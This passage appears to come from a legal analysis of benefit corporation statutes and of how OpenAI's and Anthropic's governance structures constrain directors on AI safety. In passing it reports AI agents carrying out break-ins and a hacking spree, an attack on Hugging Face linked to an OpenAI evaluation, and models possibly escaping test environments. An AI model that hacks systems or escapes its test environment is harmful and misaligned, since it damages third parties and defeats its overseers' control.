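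Stockholders enforce the model law through a benefit enforcement proceeding, a suit claiming that the company or its directors neglected the public benefit. Under the text reproduced in Prince's *B Lab Statutory Model*, only the company itself, holders of 2% of a class of its shares, or owners of 5% of its parent company can bring one. The suit cannot win damages from the company for failing to create a public benefit. The model lacks Delaware's $2 million alternative for listed companies, so stockholders could need billions of dollars of stock to sue the directors of a large listed developer.

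Maryland's own act did not include this proceeding. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to the Vermont Benefit Corporations Act*, passed the same year, has a section on who can sue.

The model law also requires a yearly report, with an unusual protection for dissent. A company may have a "benefit director", who reports on how well it has pursued its public benefit. If that director resigns and explains why in writing, the company must attach the letter to its report. The New Hampshire General Court copied this rule in *Preparation of Annual Benefit Report*. Under such a rule, an AI developer would have to show its stockholders a benefit director's resignation letter that warned about safety.

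### Nevada and California

The Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 78B* (2013) follows the model closely but gives founders two useful options. The charter can rank a specific public benefit above other interests, and the charter or bylaws can authorize someone who owns no stock to bring an enforcement proceeding. An AI developer could therefore put preventing catastrophic accidents first and let an outside safety organization sue if the board ignored that priority, but few founders are likely to adopt such terms.

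Nevada also lets any director sue, and requires the board to say in each yearly report whether it thinks the company materially failed to pursue its public benefit. That reporting requirement makes it harder for a board to obscure a failure by listing good works, although the board is still judging its own performance.

California offers social purpose corporations as well as benefit corporations. Founders of a social purpose corporation choose a special purpose, such as reducing the harm the company does to society. Directors give that purpose whatever weight they think relevant, under the California Legislature's *Corporations Code section 2700*. This duty is weaker than the model law's, but any stockholder can bring a derivative suit to enforce it, according to the Nonprofit Law Blog's *California Social Purpose Corporation*.

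California's disclosure rules are stronger than Delaware's. Suppose an AI developer's annual report promises $200 million for safety research, and managers later move half of the money to marketing. The California Legislature's *Corporations Code section 3501* requires the board to tell stockholders within 45 days, and normally to publish the news, if the lost research would probably have had a material effect on the company's special purpose. A Delaware PBC might not have to report the same cut for up to two years. But few companies have adopted the California form. By October 2015, more than three years after it became available, founders had created only 77.

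### Britain and France

Parliament created the community interest company in 2004 for businesses that serve a community. A regulator approves each one and can investigate it, remove its directors if it is mismanaged, and sue on its behalf. The public therefore does not have to rely on a stockholder with the money and interest to sue.

An "asset lock" stops the owners from taking most of the company's wealth. The company generally cannot transfer property for less than it is worth, except to a similarly restricted body or for the community's benefit. It can pay no more than 35% of its distributable profits as dividends to private investors. If it closes, these investors get back what they paid for their shares, and any surplus goes to another restricted body, such as a charity. These limits would protect a mission well but would make it very hard to raise the tens of billions of dollars that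 leading AI developers spend.

Section 172 of the Companies Act 2006 requires directors of ordinary British companies to consider employees, suppliers, customers, the community and the environment, but only as part of promoting the company's success for its members. Large companies must publish a yearly statement of how their directors considered these interests. In 2023 the environmental charity ClientEarth, which owned 27 Shell shares, tried to sue Shell's directors over their climate strategy. The High Court refused permission because directors, not judges, are responsible for weighing these considerations.

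France introduced the *société à mission* (company with a mission) in 2019. Such a company writes social and environmental objectives into its articles, the French equivalent of a charter. A committee that includes at least one employee monitors progress, and an independent body checks the results at least every two years. If the company fails to meet its objectives, a prosecutor or any interested person can ask a court to make it stop using the label. This gives outsiders more power than any of the American statutes. However, the court cannot order the company to pursue its mission under this procedure.

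| Form | What directors must weigh | Who can enforce it | What the company must report | How it can leave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model benefit corporation law | Stockholders, workers, customers, communities, the environment and the public benefit | The company, holders of 2% of a class, or owners of 5% of its parent | A yearly report using an outside standard, with no audit required | Two-thirds of every class |
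| Nevada benefit corporation | Much the same, with the option of ranking one benefit first | The same, plus any director and anyone the charter or bylaws authorize | A yearly report, posted online, that discloses material failures | Two-thirds of every class |
| California social purpose corporation | The special purpose, with whatever weight directors think relevant | Any stockholder | A yearly report, plus prompt notice if it drops the purpose or withholds important spending | Two-thirds of every class; the company may have to buy out those who object |
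| UK community interest company | The community's benefit | The regulator, or a member with a court's permission | A yearly public report | It can become a charity but not an ordinary company |
| French *société à mission* | The objectives in its articles | A prosecutor or any interested person, to remove the label | A yearly committee report and a published outside check | A vote to amend the articles, usually by two-thirds |
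| Ordinary UK company (section 172) | Members' benefit, with regard to other groups | The company, or a member with a court's permission | A yearly statement, if the company is large | It cannot opt out |

### xAI's year as a benefit corporation

Benefit corporation status gives the public little protection when a company's owners change their minds, as Elon Musk's xAI shows. xAI incorporated in Nevada as a conventional company in March 2023 and became a benefit corporation the next month, according to the Future of Life Institute. Its charter adopted the statute's general purpose of benefiting society and the environment. In May 2024, xAI amended the charter again to give up the status.

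Nevada's benefit corporation law requires a two-thirds vote of every class of stock for this change but no public announcement, and xAI made none. Anyone could have looked up the amendment in the state's records, but the change did not become widely known until August 2025.

In the meantime, xAI had joined Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission. xAI described itself in court as a Nevada benefit corporation from November 2024 and was still doing so in May 2025, a year after it had dropped the status. OpenAI (2025) made the same mistake in its April 2025 counterclaims, which called xAI a public benefit corporation. xAI's lawyers may have relied on old information rather than tried to mislead anyone.

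If xAI used the calendar year, it also had the status for only one fiscal year-end, and its first report to stockholders would normally have been due by late April 2024, shortly before it gave up the status. After that, its directors no longer had to consider the public's interests for their own sake. People who lived near its data centers or used its chatbot had no right to vote on the change or challenge it.

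### How many companies use the form, and do they report?

Nobody knows how many American benefit corporations exist. The Grunin Center found public data in only 13 jurisdictions, which together listed 6,824 companies. Colorado had 3,057 of them, but only about 1,000 were in good standing in April 2026. Excluding the rest would reduce the total to roughly 4,800. But the figures leave out Delaware, which publishes no list and probably has one of the largest populations. Bloomberg Law (2018), citing *Forbes*, put the national total at roughly 5,000 at the start of 2018. The two counts used different methods, so they do not show whether the number has grown.

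An analysis of 1,530 benefit corporations, done when 34 states had benefit corporation laws, found that most had not published the reports they owed and many had no website. Some may have been tiny or inactive. But the law gives even an active company little reason to comply. Joo (2025), in *Can Entity Law Cure Corporate Social Irresponsibility?*, points out that the model law sets no penalty for failing to file a report or for filing an inaccurate one. B Lab, which developed the model law, states on its website that it has "No role in oversight".

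A published report can also be uninformative. One standard that satisfies the model law is B Lab's own certification, which is separate from benefit corporation status and open to companies of any legal form. When Joo wrote, a company needed 80 out of 200 points to be certified, with no minimum in any category, so a good record on customer relations could make up for a poor one on pollution.

Joo contrasts two companies that sought this certification. Nespresso, Nestlé's disposable-pod coffee business, obtained it in 2022. In its published answers, it withheld its lowest hourly wage and said it had verified none of the listed aspects of its suppliers' labor and environmental performance. A year later, Chris King, a small maker of bicycle parts with unusually low-waste machinery, failed to get recertified and gave up. The two cases show that a score can depend on how well a business fits the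 questionnaire, though they cannot show how often the standard misjudges companies. An AI developer could score well on office recycling and staff benefits without being asked whether its models can escape a test environment.

### Investors, listed companies and lawsuits

Investors do not seem to avoid public benefit corporations. OpenAI and Anthropic have both raised enormous sums in that form. When Veeva Systems, which makes software for drug companies, asked its stockholders to approve a conversion in 2021, about 99% of the votes cast were in favor. But when activists proposed the same change at other large companies that year over management's objections, they generally won only a few percent of the vote. Investors may be following management's advice more than expressing a view about public benefit. They may also accept the form because they expect it to change very little.

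In early 2017, Laureate Education, a chain of for-profit universities, became the first benefit corporation to list on a stock exchange. Listed benefit corporations have since fared very differently. Veeva has remained highly profitable, while AppHarvest, which grew vegetables in large greenhouses, listed in 2021 and went bankrupt in 2023. With so few companies, in such different industries, we can learn almost nothing about the effect of the legal form from their share prices.

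*Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (Dammann, 2024) argues that the statutes' default rules undermine listed companies' commitment to their declared benefits. A related problem is that investors can replace the people who believe in the mission, as the French food company Danone illustrates. More than 99% of the votes at its 2020 stockholder meeting favored becoming a *société à mission*. Less than a year later, after activist funds complained about the company's performance, the board removed the chief executive, Emmanuel Faber, who had championed the change. Danone kept the legal form. Joo uses Faber as an example of how corporate leaders depend on investors who want profit.

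Hardly anyone sues to enforce a public benefit, and no court appears to have held directors liable for neglecting one. Even the MPower case was mainly about whether investors had received a good enough deal.

Joo's account of Patagonia, the outdoor clothing company, helps explain why. The company's charter names a "Just, Equitable and Supportive Working Environment" as one of its public benefits. In June 2024 Patagonia gave 90 customer service workers three days to choose between moving to one of seven cities and leaving with severance pay. The workers could not bring an enforcement proceeding because they were not stockholders. A trust controlled by the founding family holds all the voting stock, and an environmental nonprofit holds the nonvoting stock. Joo thinks the promise was too vague for even a stockholder to prove a violation.

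### Does the form change conduct?

The law professor Michael Dorff, whose book Joo reviews, calls these statutes "good reinforcement tools but not good enforcement tools". On this view, a charter commitment and a yearly report help people who already care about a mission notice their shortcomings and argue for the mission inside the company. Rumpl, a small blanket maker, said B Lab's assessment gave it "a clear roadmap to improvement". Critics suspect that companies use the form mainly for publicity, and *The Future or Fancy?* (Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon, 2021) describes this debate.

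It is hard to tell who is right because companies choose the form themselves. If benefit corporations treat the public better than other companies do, their founders may simply have cared more to begin with. Patagonia began giving 1% of its sales to environmental groups in 1985, decades before it became a benefit corporation. In the analysis of 1,530 companies, the excellent reports likewise came from companies that had already focused on social responsibility or had obtained B Lab's certification. If companies with poor reputations adopt the form to improve their image, however, a simple comparison would make the form look worse than it is.

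Laws that apply automatically offer a somewhat better test. Most states, though not Delaware, have constituency statutes, which allow directors of every company to consider workers, customers and communities. A 2022 working paper by Jitendra Aswani and colleagues, which Joo cites, found that companies in these states paid less attention to stockholders' concerns but no more to anyone else's. The result may not apply to benefit corporations, whose directors are required to consider the public rather than just permitted to. If it does, becoming a benefit corporation would give an AI developer's directors more freedom from investors without making the people exposed to its models any safer.

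## What do OpenAI's directors owe, and to whom?

Most of OpenAI's directors sit on two boards and owe different duties on each. As directors of the OpenAI Foundation, a Delaware nonprofit, they must serve its charitable mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. As directors of OpenAI Group PBC, which the foundation controls, they must usually balance that mission against the other interests that Delaware's benefit corporation statute protects. On safety and security issues, however, the company's certificate of incorporation lets them consider only the mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can go to court on the public's behalf to enforce the foundation's duties, whereas the public has no such representative at an ordinary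 benefit corporation.

### What a charity's directors owe

The directors of a charity owe care and loyalty to its purpose. Suppose a charity runs a free clinic and a developer offers $50 million for the building. The directors must ask whether selling would help the charity treat patients, and they cannot pay the money out to themselves or to investors. If they sold the building cheaply to a friend, another director or the attorney general could sue them, but the patients normally could not.

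The law limits these suits because almost anyone could claim to benefit from a charity with a broad purpose. Enforcement therefore depends largely on a public official who also supervises thousands of other charities. In OpenAI's case, the attorney general of Delaware represents "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general also has authority over OpenAI. That office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) explains that the office supervises charities from other states if they do business or hold assets in California.

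OpenAI's directors have to judge whether releasing a model this month is good for humanity. Informed people disagree about that, and the directors can't measure it the way a clinic's directors can count patients treated. A court would probably defer to an honest and informed judgment, much as it defers to business decisions.

### From research lab to for-profit arm

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Elon Musk, one of its founders, gave it $38 million over several years. By 2017 the founders believed they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk wanted control, the others disagreed, and he left the board in 2018.

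That April the lab published the OpenAI Charter, which claimed a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity. This described the nonprofit directors' legal position fairly well, because charity law already required them to serve the public and an attorney general could sue if they did not. The Charter alone could not bind the directors, since a board can rewrite its own policy document.

The Charter's most specific promise is to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI's own directors would decide whether a rival met that description. The PBC has since adopted the Charter as its guiding principles, and a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called this a key concession. However, Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that the promise does not legally bind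 the PBC because it is not in the certificate of incorporation.

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, that capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Anything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. The subsidiary was a partnership and later a limited liability company. Delaware law allows the agreements governing both forms to reduce or remove the duties managers would otherwise owe investors, so OpenAI could put its mission ahead of profit by contract. OpenAI also reserved control of AGI for the nonprofit. Despite these terms, Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023.

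### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors made the decision. The other two were Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

The four directors had no duty to protect the value of Microsoft's stake. One of them, Helen Toner, reportedly told executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. That view was at least arguable because they were directors of a charity and owed their loyalty to its purpose, which the company existed to serve. A director of a conventional corporation who acted on the same view would risk a lawsuit for disloyalty.

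More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and some investors considered suing. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the episode for the new board. According to OpenAI's summary, the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The summary attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety. No court has ruled on whether dismissing Altman or reinstating him was consistent with the directors' duties.

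### What the attorneys general obtained

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. A public benefit corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit would hold a minority stake and fund work in areas such as health care and education. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review two months earlier and hired the investment bank Moelis to study the finances. In May 2025, under pressure from Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in charge. It completed the restructuring on October 28, after both attorneys general agreed not to object.

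Their two agreements with OpenAI contain much the same commitments. The PBC has the same mission as the foundation and cannot change it without the foundation's written approval. Only the foundation can appoint the PBC's directors, and it can also remove them. The PBC must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, whereas Delaware's statute requires only a report to stockholders every two years.

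The foundation also keeps the Safety and Security Committee, which can require safeguards or halt the release of a model, even one that passes the company's own risk thresholds. A contract with the PBC is supposed to give the committee an effective right of approval over safety decisions. The committee's chair cannot sit on the PBC's board but can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its members. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has been chair since before the restructuring.

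The table compares the outcome with the earlier structure and the first proposal, using Not For Private Gain's analysis.

| | Structure from 2019 | Proposal of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No; directors would at best balance the two | Only on safety and security issues |
| Nonprofit's control | It managed the for-profit arm | The votes of a minority stockholder | It appoints the directors and can block safety decisions |
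| Attorneys general's oversight | The whole enterprise, through the nonprofit | Almost none over the business | The nonprofit's use of its control, and the agreed commitments |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No commitment | No special right |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | About 2% of the equity, plus all profits above the caps | A stake reportedly worth about $30 billion | 26% of the equity, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant for more shares |

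Other stockholders can remove PBC directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, and the foundation chooses the replacements. While the foundation held 26% of the shares, they needed about 90% of the remaining votes to reach two-thirds without it. They will need a smaller percentage if new investors dilute the foundation's stake.

The foundation could also give up control voluntarily. The memorandum leaves that decision to the foundation's board, subject to the directors' duties, and requires 21 days' notice to the attorney general before the foundation consents to a change of control. The attorney general can't veto the change and would have to go to court to stop it.

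### How the mission-only clause works

On safety and security issues, the mission-only clause takes away the PBC directors' usual freedom to balance interests. They must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest".

Suppose a new model would earn OpenAI $3 billion but might help criminals attack hospitals. The board of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh the money against patients' safety and approve the release. OpenAI's board cannot count the $3 billion as a benefit to stockholders. It has to decide whether humanity would be better off if the model were released.

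The directors could still consider the money in that decision. Revenue pays for research, which they might believe will benefit humanity. They might also think that a quick release will keep OpenAI ahead of a less careful competitor. The OpenAI Charter supports this reasoning, since it treats being at the forefront of AI as necessary for influencing how AGI affects society. OpenAI's directors can therefore justify profit as a way to serve the mission, much as directors of a conventional company can justify safety measures by their long-term returns.

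The clause therefore rules out a motive but hardly any outcomes, so it matters most when there is a record of the motive. Minutes showing that the board approved a risky model to support the share price before a stock market listing would be evidence of a breach at OpenAI. At another PBC, they would show only that the directors had given stockholders a lot of weight.

The clause may conflict with the benefit corporation statute. Section 365(a) requires directors to balance competing interests, and a certificate of incorporation normally cannot contradict the statute. The memorandum relies on section 141(a), which lets a certificate change how a company's board manages it. A stockholder angry about a costly delay could argue that section 141(a) does not let a certificate override section 365(a). The argument would probably make little difference, because informed and disinterested directors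 who put safety first would satisfy section 365(b) anyway.

The statute might give less protection to directors who put profit first on a safety issue. Section 365(b) protects decisions that involve balancing, and section 365(c) excuses a failure to balance. A clause in OpenAI's certificate forbids balancing on these issues, so a court would have good reason to apply neither section. Directors who knowingly broke the clause could then be liable for bad faith. On this reading, the clause is much stronger than the balancing requirement it replaces, but no court has ruled on it.

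### Who decides what counts as a safety issue?

Neither attorney general's agreement defines "safety and security". The California memorandum applies the clause to everything the committee does in its official role and to the PBC board's decisions on the same matters. The committee's authority comes from a board resolution of September 15, 2024, and from its contract with the PBC. Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that OpenAI has not published either document or explained how it interprets "safety and security".

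In practice, managers and the PBC's board probably decide first whether an issue belongs to the committee. Releasing a model that can help design a virus obviously does. It is less clear whether the clause covers a military contract, a cut in the number of safety researchers or a campaign against an AI safety bill. All three could affect public safety, but a company could classify them as sales, staffing and public policy. Not For Private Gain regrets that the clause does not expressly cover lobbying, and has asked OpenAI to reveal whether the committee reviewed its contract with the Pentagon.

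The clause binds directors, but employees make most of the daily decisions about safety. An engineer who skips a test to meet a deadline does not breach the clause. A plaintiff would have to show that the directors let the engineer skip the test for the stockholders' benefit.

### Who could enforce the clause?

Several people and institutions could act if OpenAI's directors put revenue ahead of safety, but each faces a serious obstacle.

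| Who could act | What they could do | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The foundation's board | Remove PBC directors, or sue them as a stockholder | Most of its members would be acting against themselves |
| The Safety and Security Committee | Halt a release or require safeguards | Its part-time members depend on the company for information |
| California's attorney general | Sue over the foundation's duties, or enforce the memorandum in a San Francisco court | OpenAI controls most of the evidence |
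| Delaware's attorney general | Sue over the foundation's duties | The same |
| Other stockholders | Sue the PBC's directors | They may need a very large stake, and may profit from faster releases |
| Members of the public | Complain to an attorney general | They cannot sue over directors' duties |

The foundation's 26% stake was worth $130 billion at the restructuring, implying the whole company was worth $500 billion. If the ownership threshold for suits over balancing applies to the mission-only clause, stockholders would have needed $10 billion of stock to sue. They might argue that the threshold does not apply because the clause forbids balancing. A stock market listing could give many more investors the right to sue, because $2 million of stock would then be enough in either case. OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for an offering in June 2026, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files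 paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026).

The attorneys general have the best chance of enforcing the clause. They can argue that the foundation's directors breached their own duties by failing to remove PBC directors who ignored the mission, or by letting a dangerous release go ahead for commercial reasons. Bonta's promise not to object to the restructuring depends on the accuracy of what OpenAI told him. If the company misled him, he could try to reopen the deal. But the memorandum sets no penalties, and the foundation signed it, not the PBC. If the PBC failed to publish a report, Bonta would probably have to pursue the foundation for not making the PBC publish it.

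An elected attorney general also has to consider the state's voters. The memorandum opens with praise for OpenAI's jobs and tax revenue, and its first commitment is to keep both headquarters in California. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists that commitment alongside safety and the protection of charitable assets. A state official who wants a large employer to stay may hesitate to ask a court to halt its main product.

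California's suit over the 2026 break-ins does not rely on the foundation's charitable duties, even though the foundation is a defendant. In the suit, the state accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than public information (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The memorandum provided for regular meetings and "timely information", so if the accusation is true, the attorney general has not got what he needs from those meetings.

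### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk tried to enforce the nonprofit's mission himself. In 2024 he sued in federal court, alleging that Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, with Microsoft's help. A charitable trust arises when someone gives property for a particular charitable purpose, and the recipient must use it for that purpose. If Musk's donations had created one, he might be able to sue as a donor despite the usual limits on who can enforce a charity's duties. OpenAI's lawyers replied that he had given the $38 million without conditions, so he had no trust to enforce.

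Musk's lawyers argued that OpenAI's leaders had moved staff and intellectual property into the for-profit arm and treated the nonprofit as a "shell". They said that after a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023, the company had abandoned its commitments to safety and to sharing its technology openly. Musk asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman, dismantle the for-profit company, and order the defendants to pay up to $150 billion to the foundation. OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had supported a for-profit subsidiary and was now trying to damage a competitor of his company xAI.

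On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their decision indicated that he had known about the conduct for more than three years before filing. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the case. The jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form, so they never considered whether anyone had breached a trust, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that they also did not reach OpenAI's defense that Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire away its employees.

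Musk dismissed the ground for the decision as a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled.

The timing problem is likely to recur in suits over a charity's mission. OpenAI moved away from its original form in steps over several years. A donor who sues after the first step may have little evidence of harm, but one who waits until the change is unmistakable may miss the deadline for suing.

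### The safety committee's record

The trial also produced the best public evidence that the Safety and Security Committee uses its power. Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model's release, and that its requests for information before a final review had caused delays on many other occasions. He said the company had not resisted. OpenAI has not revealed which models the committee delayed or why, so outsiders cannot tell whether it stopped something dangerous or asked for more time for tests.

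Not For Private Gain's September 2026 assessment judged that OpenAI was keeping most of the commitments, or presumed so for lack of evidence. It rated three as potentially broken: the mission-only clause, the promise to give the foundation enough resources, and the requirement for a majority of independent directors on the PBC's board.

The evidence on whether directors followed the mission-only clause is weak at best. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but decided they did not need to stop it. That looks like a serious misjudgment, but it does not show that any director was thinking about stockholders. Nobody outside OpenAI appears to know whether managers told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

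The criticism about resources is stronger. In September the foundation had no chief executive and, as far as the public record showed, no staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That description is odd, because a foundation committee can halt the PBC's releases. OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, predated the restructuring and did not yet reflect the committee's power to stop a deployment.

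The foundation's wealth gives it another reason to hesitate before halting a release. By December 2026 it had become the largest charity in the United States, with $167 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Nearly all of that is presumably OpenAI stock. If halting a release cut the company's value by 1%, the foundation would lose about $1.7 billion on paper, more than the $1 billion it had planned to spend in a year. The foundation also has a warrant that provides extra shares if the stock rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain thinks this could also favor speed over caution.

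### Two boards with mostly the same members

In July 2026 OpenAI added two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to the boards of both its foundation and its PBC, according to *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026). Both banks are OpenAI customers. In September the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined only the foundation's board, which met a deadline in the memorandum about six weeks early. Of the foundation's 11 directors, all but Christiano and Kolter now also serve on the PBC's board.

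This overlap weakens the foundation's main power. If the PBC's directors neglected the mission, the foundation's directors would have to remove them, but the two boards are mostly the same people. The memorandum requires them to take annual training on their duties to each board, but training cannot make them independent judges of their own decisions. The overlap does help the foundation's directors know what the company is doing, whereas a fully separate board would depend more on managers' reports.

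Some directors also have financial ties to OpenAI's business partners. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the company published in October 2026, alleges a pattern of self-dealing. Its largest example is a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares. Section 144 would protect the contract if disinterested directors properly approved it, and the report card does not show that they failed to.

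Christiano's appointment put a director who openly worries about catastrophe on the safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimates the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three, but stresses that these are rough personal estimates. Christiano also writes that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to make that risk acceptable. A charity director who holds these views in good faith has ample legal grounds to vote against a release, even if the delay would cost stockholders billions. But Christiano has only one vote, and Kolter is the only other possible member of the committee who does not also owe duties to the PBC's stockholders.

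Critics have also accused OpenAI of dropping safety from its mission. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that the company removed the word "safely" when it restructured. The change appeared in the mission description in the nonprofit's tax filings. Directors' duties depend on the certificate of incorporation, and the memorandum requires the mission in the foundation's certificate to stay the same. The new wording therefore probably has no legal effect, though it may reflect the leadership's priorities.

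As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published its first annual report on the mission. That report could answer several of these questions, especially if it explained what the committee reviewed and how directors handle their two sets of duties.

### Does the PBC form work backwards at OpenAI?

Goldblatt argues in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* that OpenAI used the public benefit corporation form in the opposite way to what lawmakers intended. Delaware designed it for businesses that start with a profit motive and add a public benefit, so the statute protects directors who sacrifice some profit for the mission. Because OpenAI started with a mission and added profit, the same protection now covers directors who sacrifice some of the mission for profit.

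Suppose the board decides to put most of OpenAI's computing power into advertising products and little into medical research. Under the 2019 structure, the directors would have had to justify the decision as serving the mission. At the PBC, they can say that they balanced the interests and gave stockholders more weight this time. Goldblatt adds that the mission is too vague to test that claim against, and that exculpation protects directors from damages for the decisions that most need policing.

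The argument is convincing for commercial decisions like this one. It is weaker for safety decisions, because the mission-only clause restores something like the old rule and the foundation's directors still owe their duties to the charity. Exculpation is also less of an obstacle to an attorney general, who would probably seek an order to halt a release or replace directors rather than damages.

Not For Private Gain called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the December 2024 proposal, which would have given the foundation no power over safety and the attorneys general almost no oversight of the business. It still considers the restructuring a major loss for the public, because the nonprofit gave up the profit caps and its control of AGI. Its assessment is compatible with Goldblatt's, which compares the PBC with the mission-driven organization that preceded it. Investors have not found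 the settlement's terms too restrictive. Two months after the restructuring, SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment in OpenAI, according to The Fletcher School.

Goldblatt doubts that any corporate form can withstand steady commercial pressure that never triggers a formal check. For example, a company could gradually shorten its safety tests without any single release looking reckless to the committee. Goldblatt thinks a good structure can at least ensure that failures are visible and have consequences, so that outsiders can respond. OpenAI's structure does this poorly as long as the committee's resolution, its contract with the PBC and its reasons for delaying models remain secret.

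## What do Anthropic's directors owe, and to whom?

Anthropic's seven directors owe their duties to the company and all its stockholders. On every decision, including those about safety, they must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. No charity controls Anthropic, so no attorney general supervises its board in the way the attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise the OpenAI Foundation's board. Anthropic relies instead on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect and remove four directors but cannot make their decisions.

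### What Anthropic tells investors

The balancing requirement appears on the cover page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on October 26. The stated public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly and for humanity's long-term good. Investors therefore had clear notice that the board may sometimes put this purpose ahead of their returns. But Anthropic promised only to balance these interests, so a board could keep that promise and still usually favor profit, as long as it honestly weighed the other two interests first.

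The cover page makes no exception for safety, and neither does the cover page of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began. Nobody appears to have reported that Anthropic's charter has an equivalent of OpenAI's mission-only clause. Anthropic's directors can therefore count a dangerous model's revenue as a benefit to stockholders when they decide whether to release it, which OpenAI's directors cannot do.

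Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) supports their view, because it measures progress toward five goals, such as solving the technical problems of AI safety, using the company's own definitions of success. Anthropic plans to publish the report every year, twice as often as Delaware requires. The report ends with commentary from the Trust, whose trustees own no Anthropic stock, so their comments should be more independent than the company's assessment of itself.

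Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that Twitter's sale to Elon Musk in 2022 shows what the public benefit form is meant to prevent. Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought he was the wrong owner. Anthropic's directors could turn down such an offer for the public's sake. For now they would rarely need to, because the founders have enough votes to defeat a merger.

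### Five classes of stock

Only Class A of Anthropic's five classes of common stock was for sale to the public. The table draws on the registration statement and Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
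| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects four of the seven directors | None |

The general vote elects the other three directors and decides most other questions put to stockholders. The Class F share alone would be enough to reelect Dario Amodei, even if every other Class A holder opposed him. Anthropic warns investors that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

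The founders decide by majority how to vote the Class F share. If no majority agrees, its votes are divided in the same proportion as the Class A votes. The share disappears once there have been fewer than three founders still at the company for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. Staggered terms slow a hostile takeover because an investor who wins one election gains only some of the seats.

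Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83, and has pledged to give away 80% of them. These gifts will not reduce the founders' control, because the Class F vote does not depend on Class A shares. The founders' company probably counts as a controlling stockholder under Delaware's 2025 definition, so the founders' own deals with Anthropic could face entire fairness review if they lack the approvals that section 144 requires.

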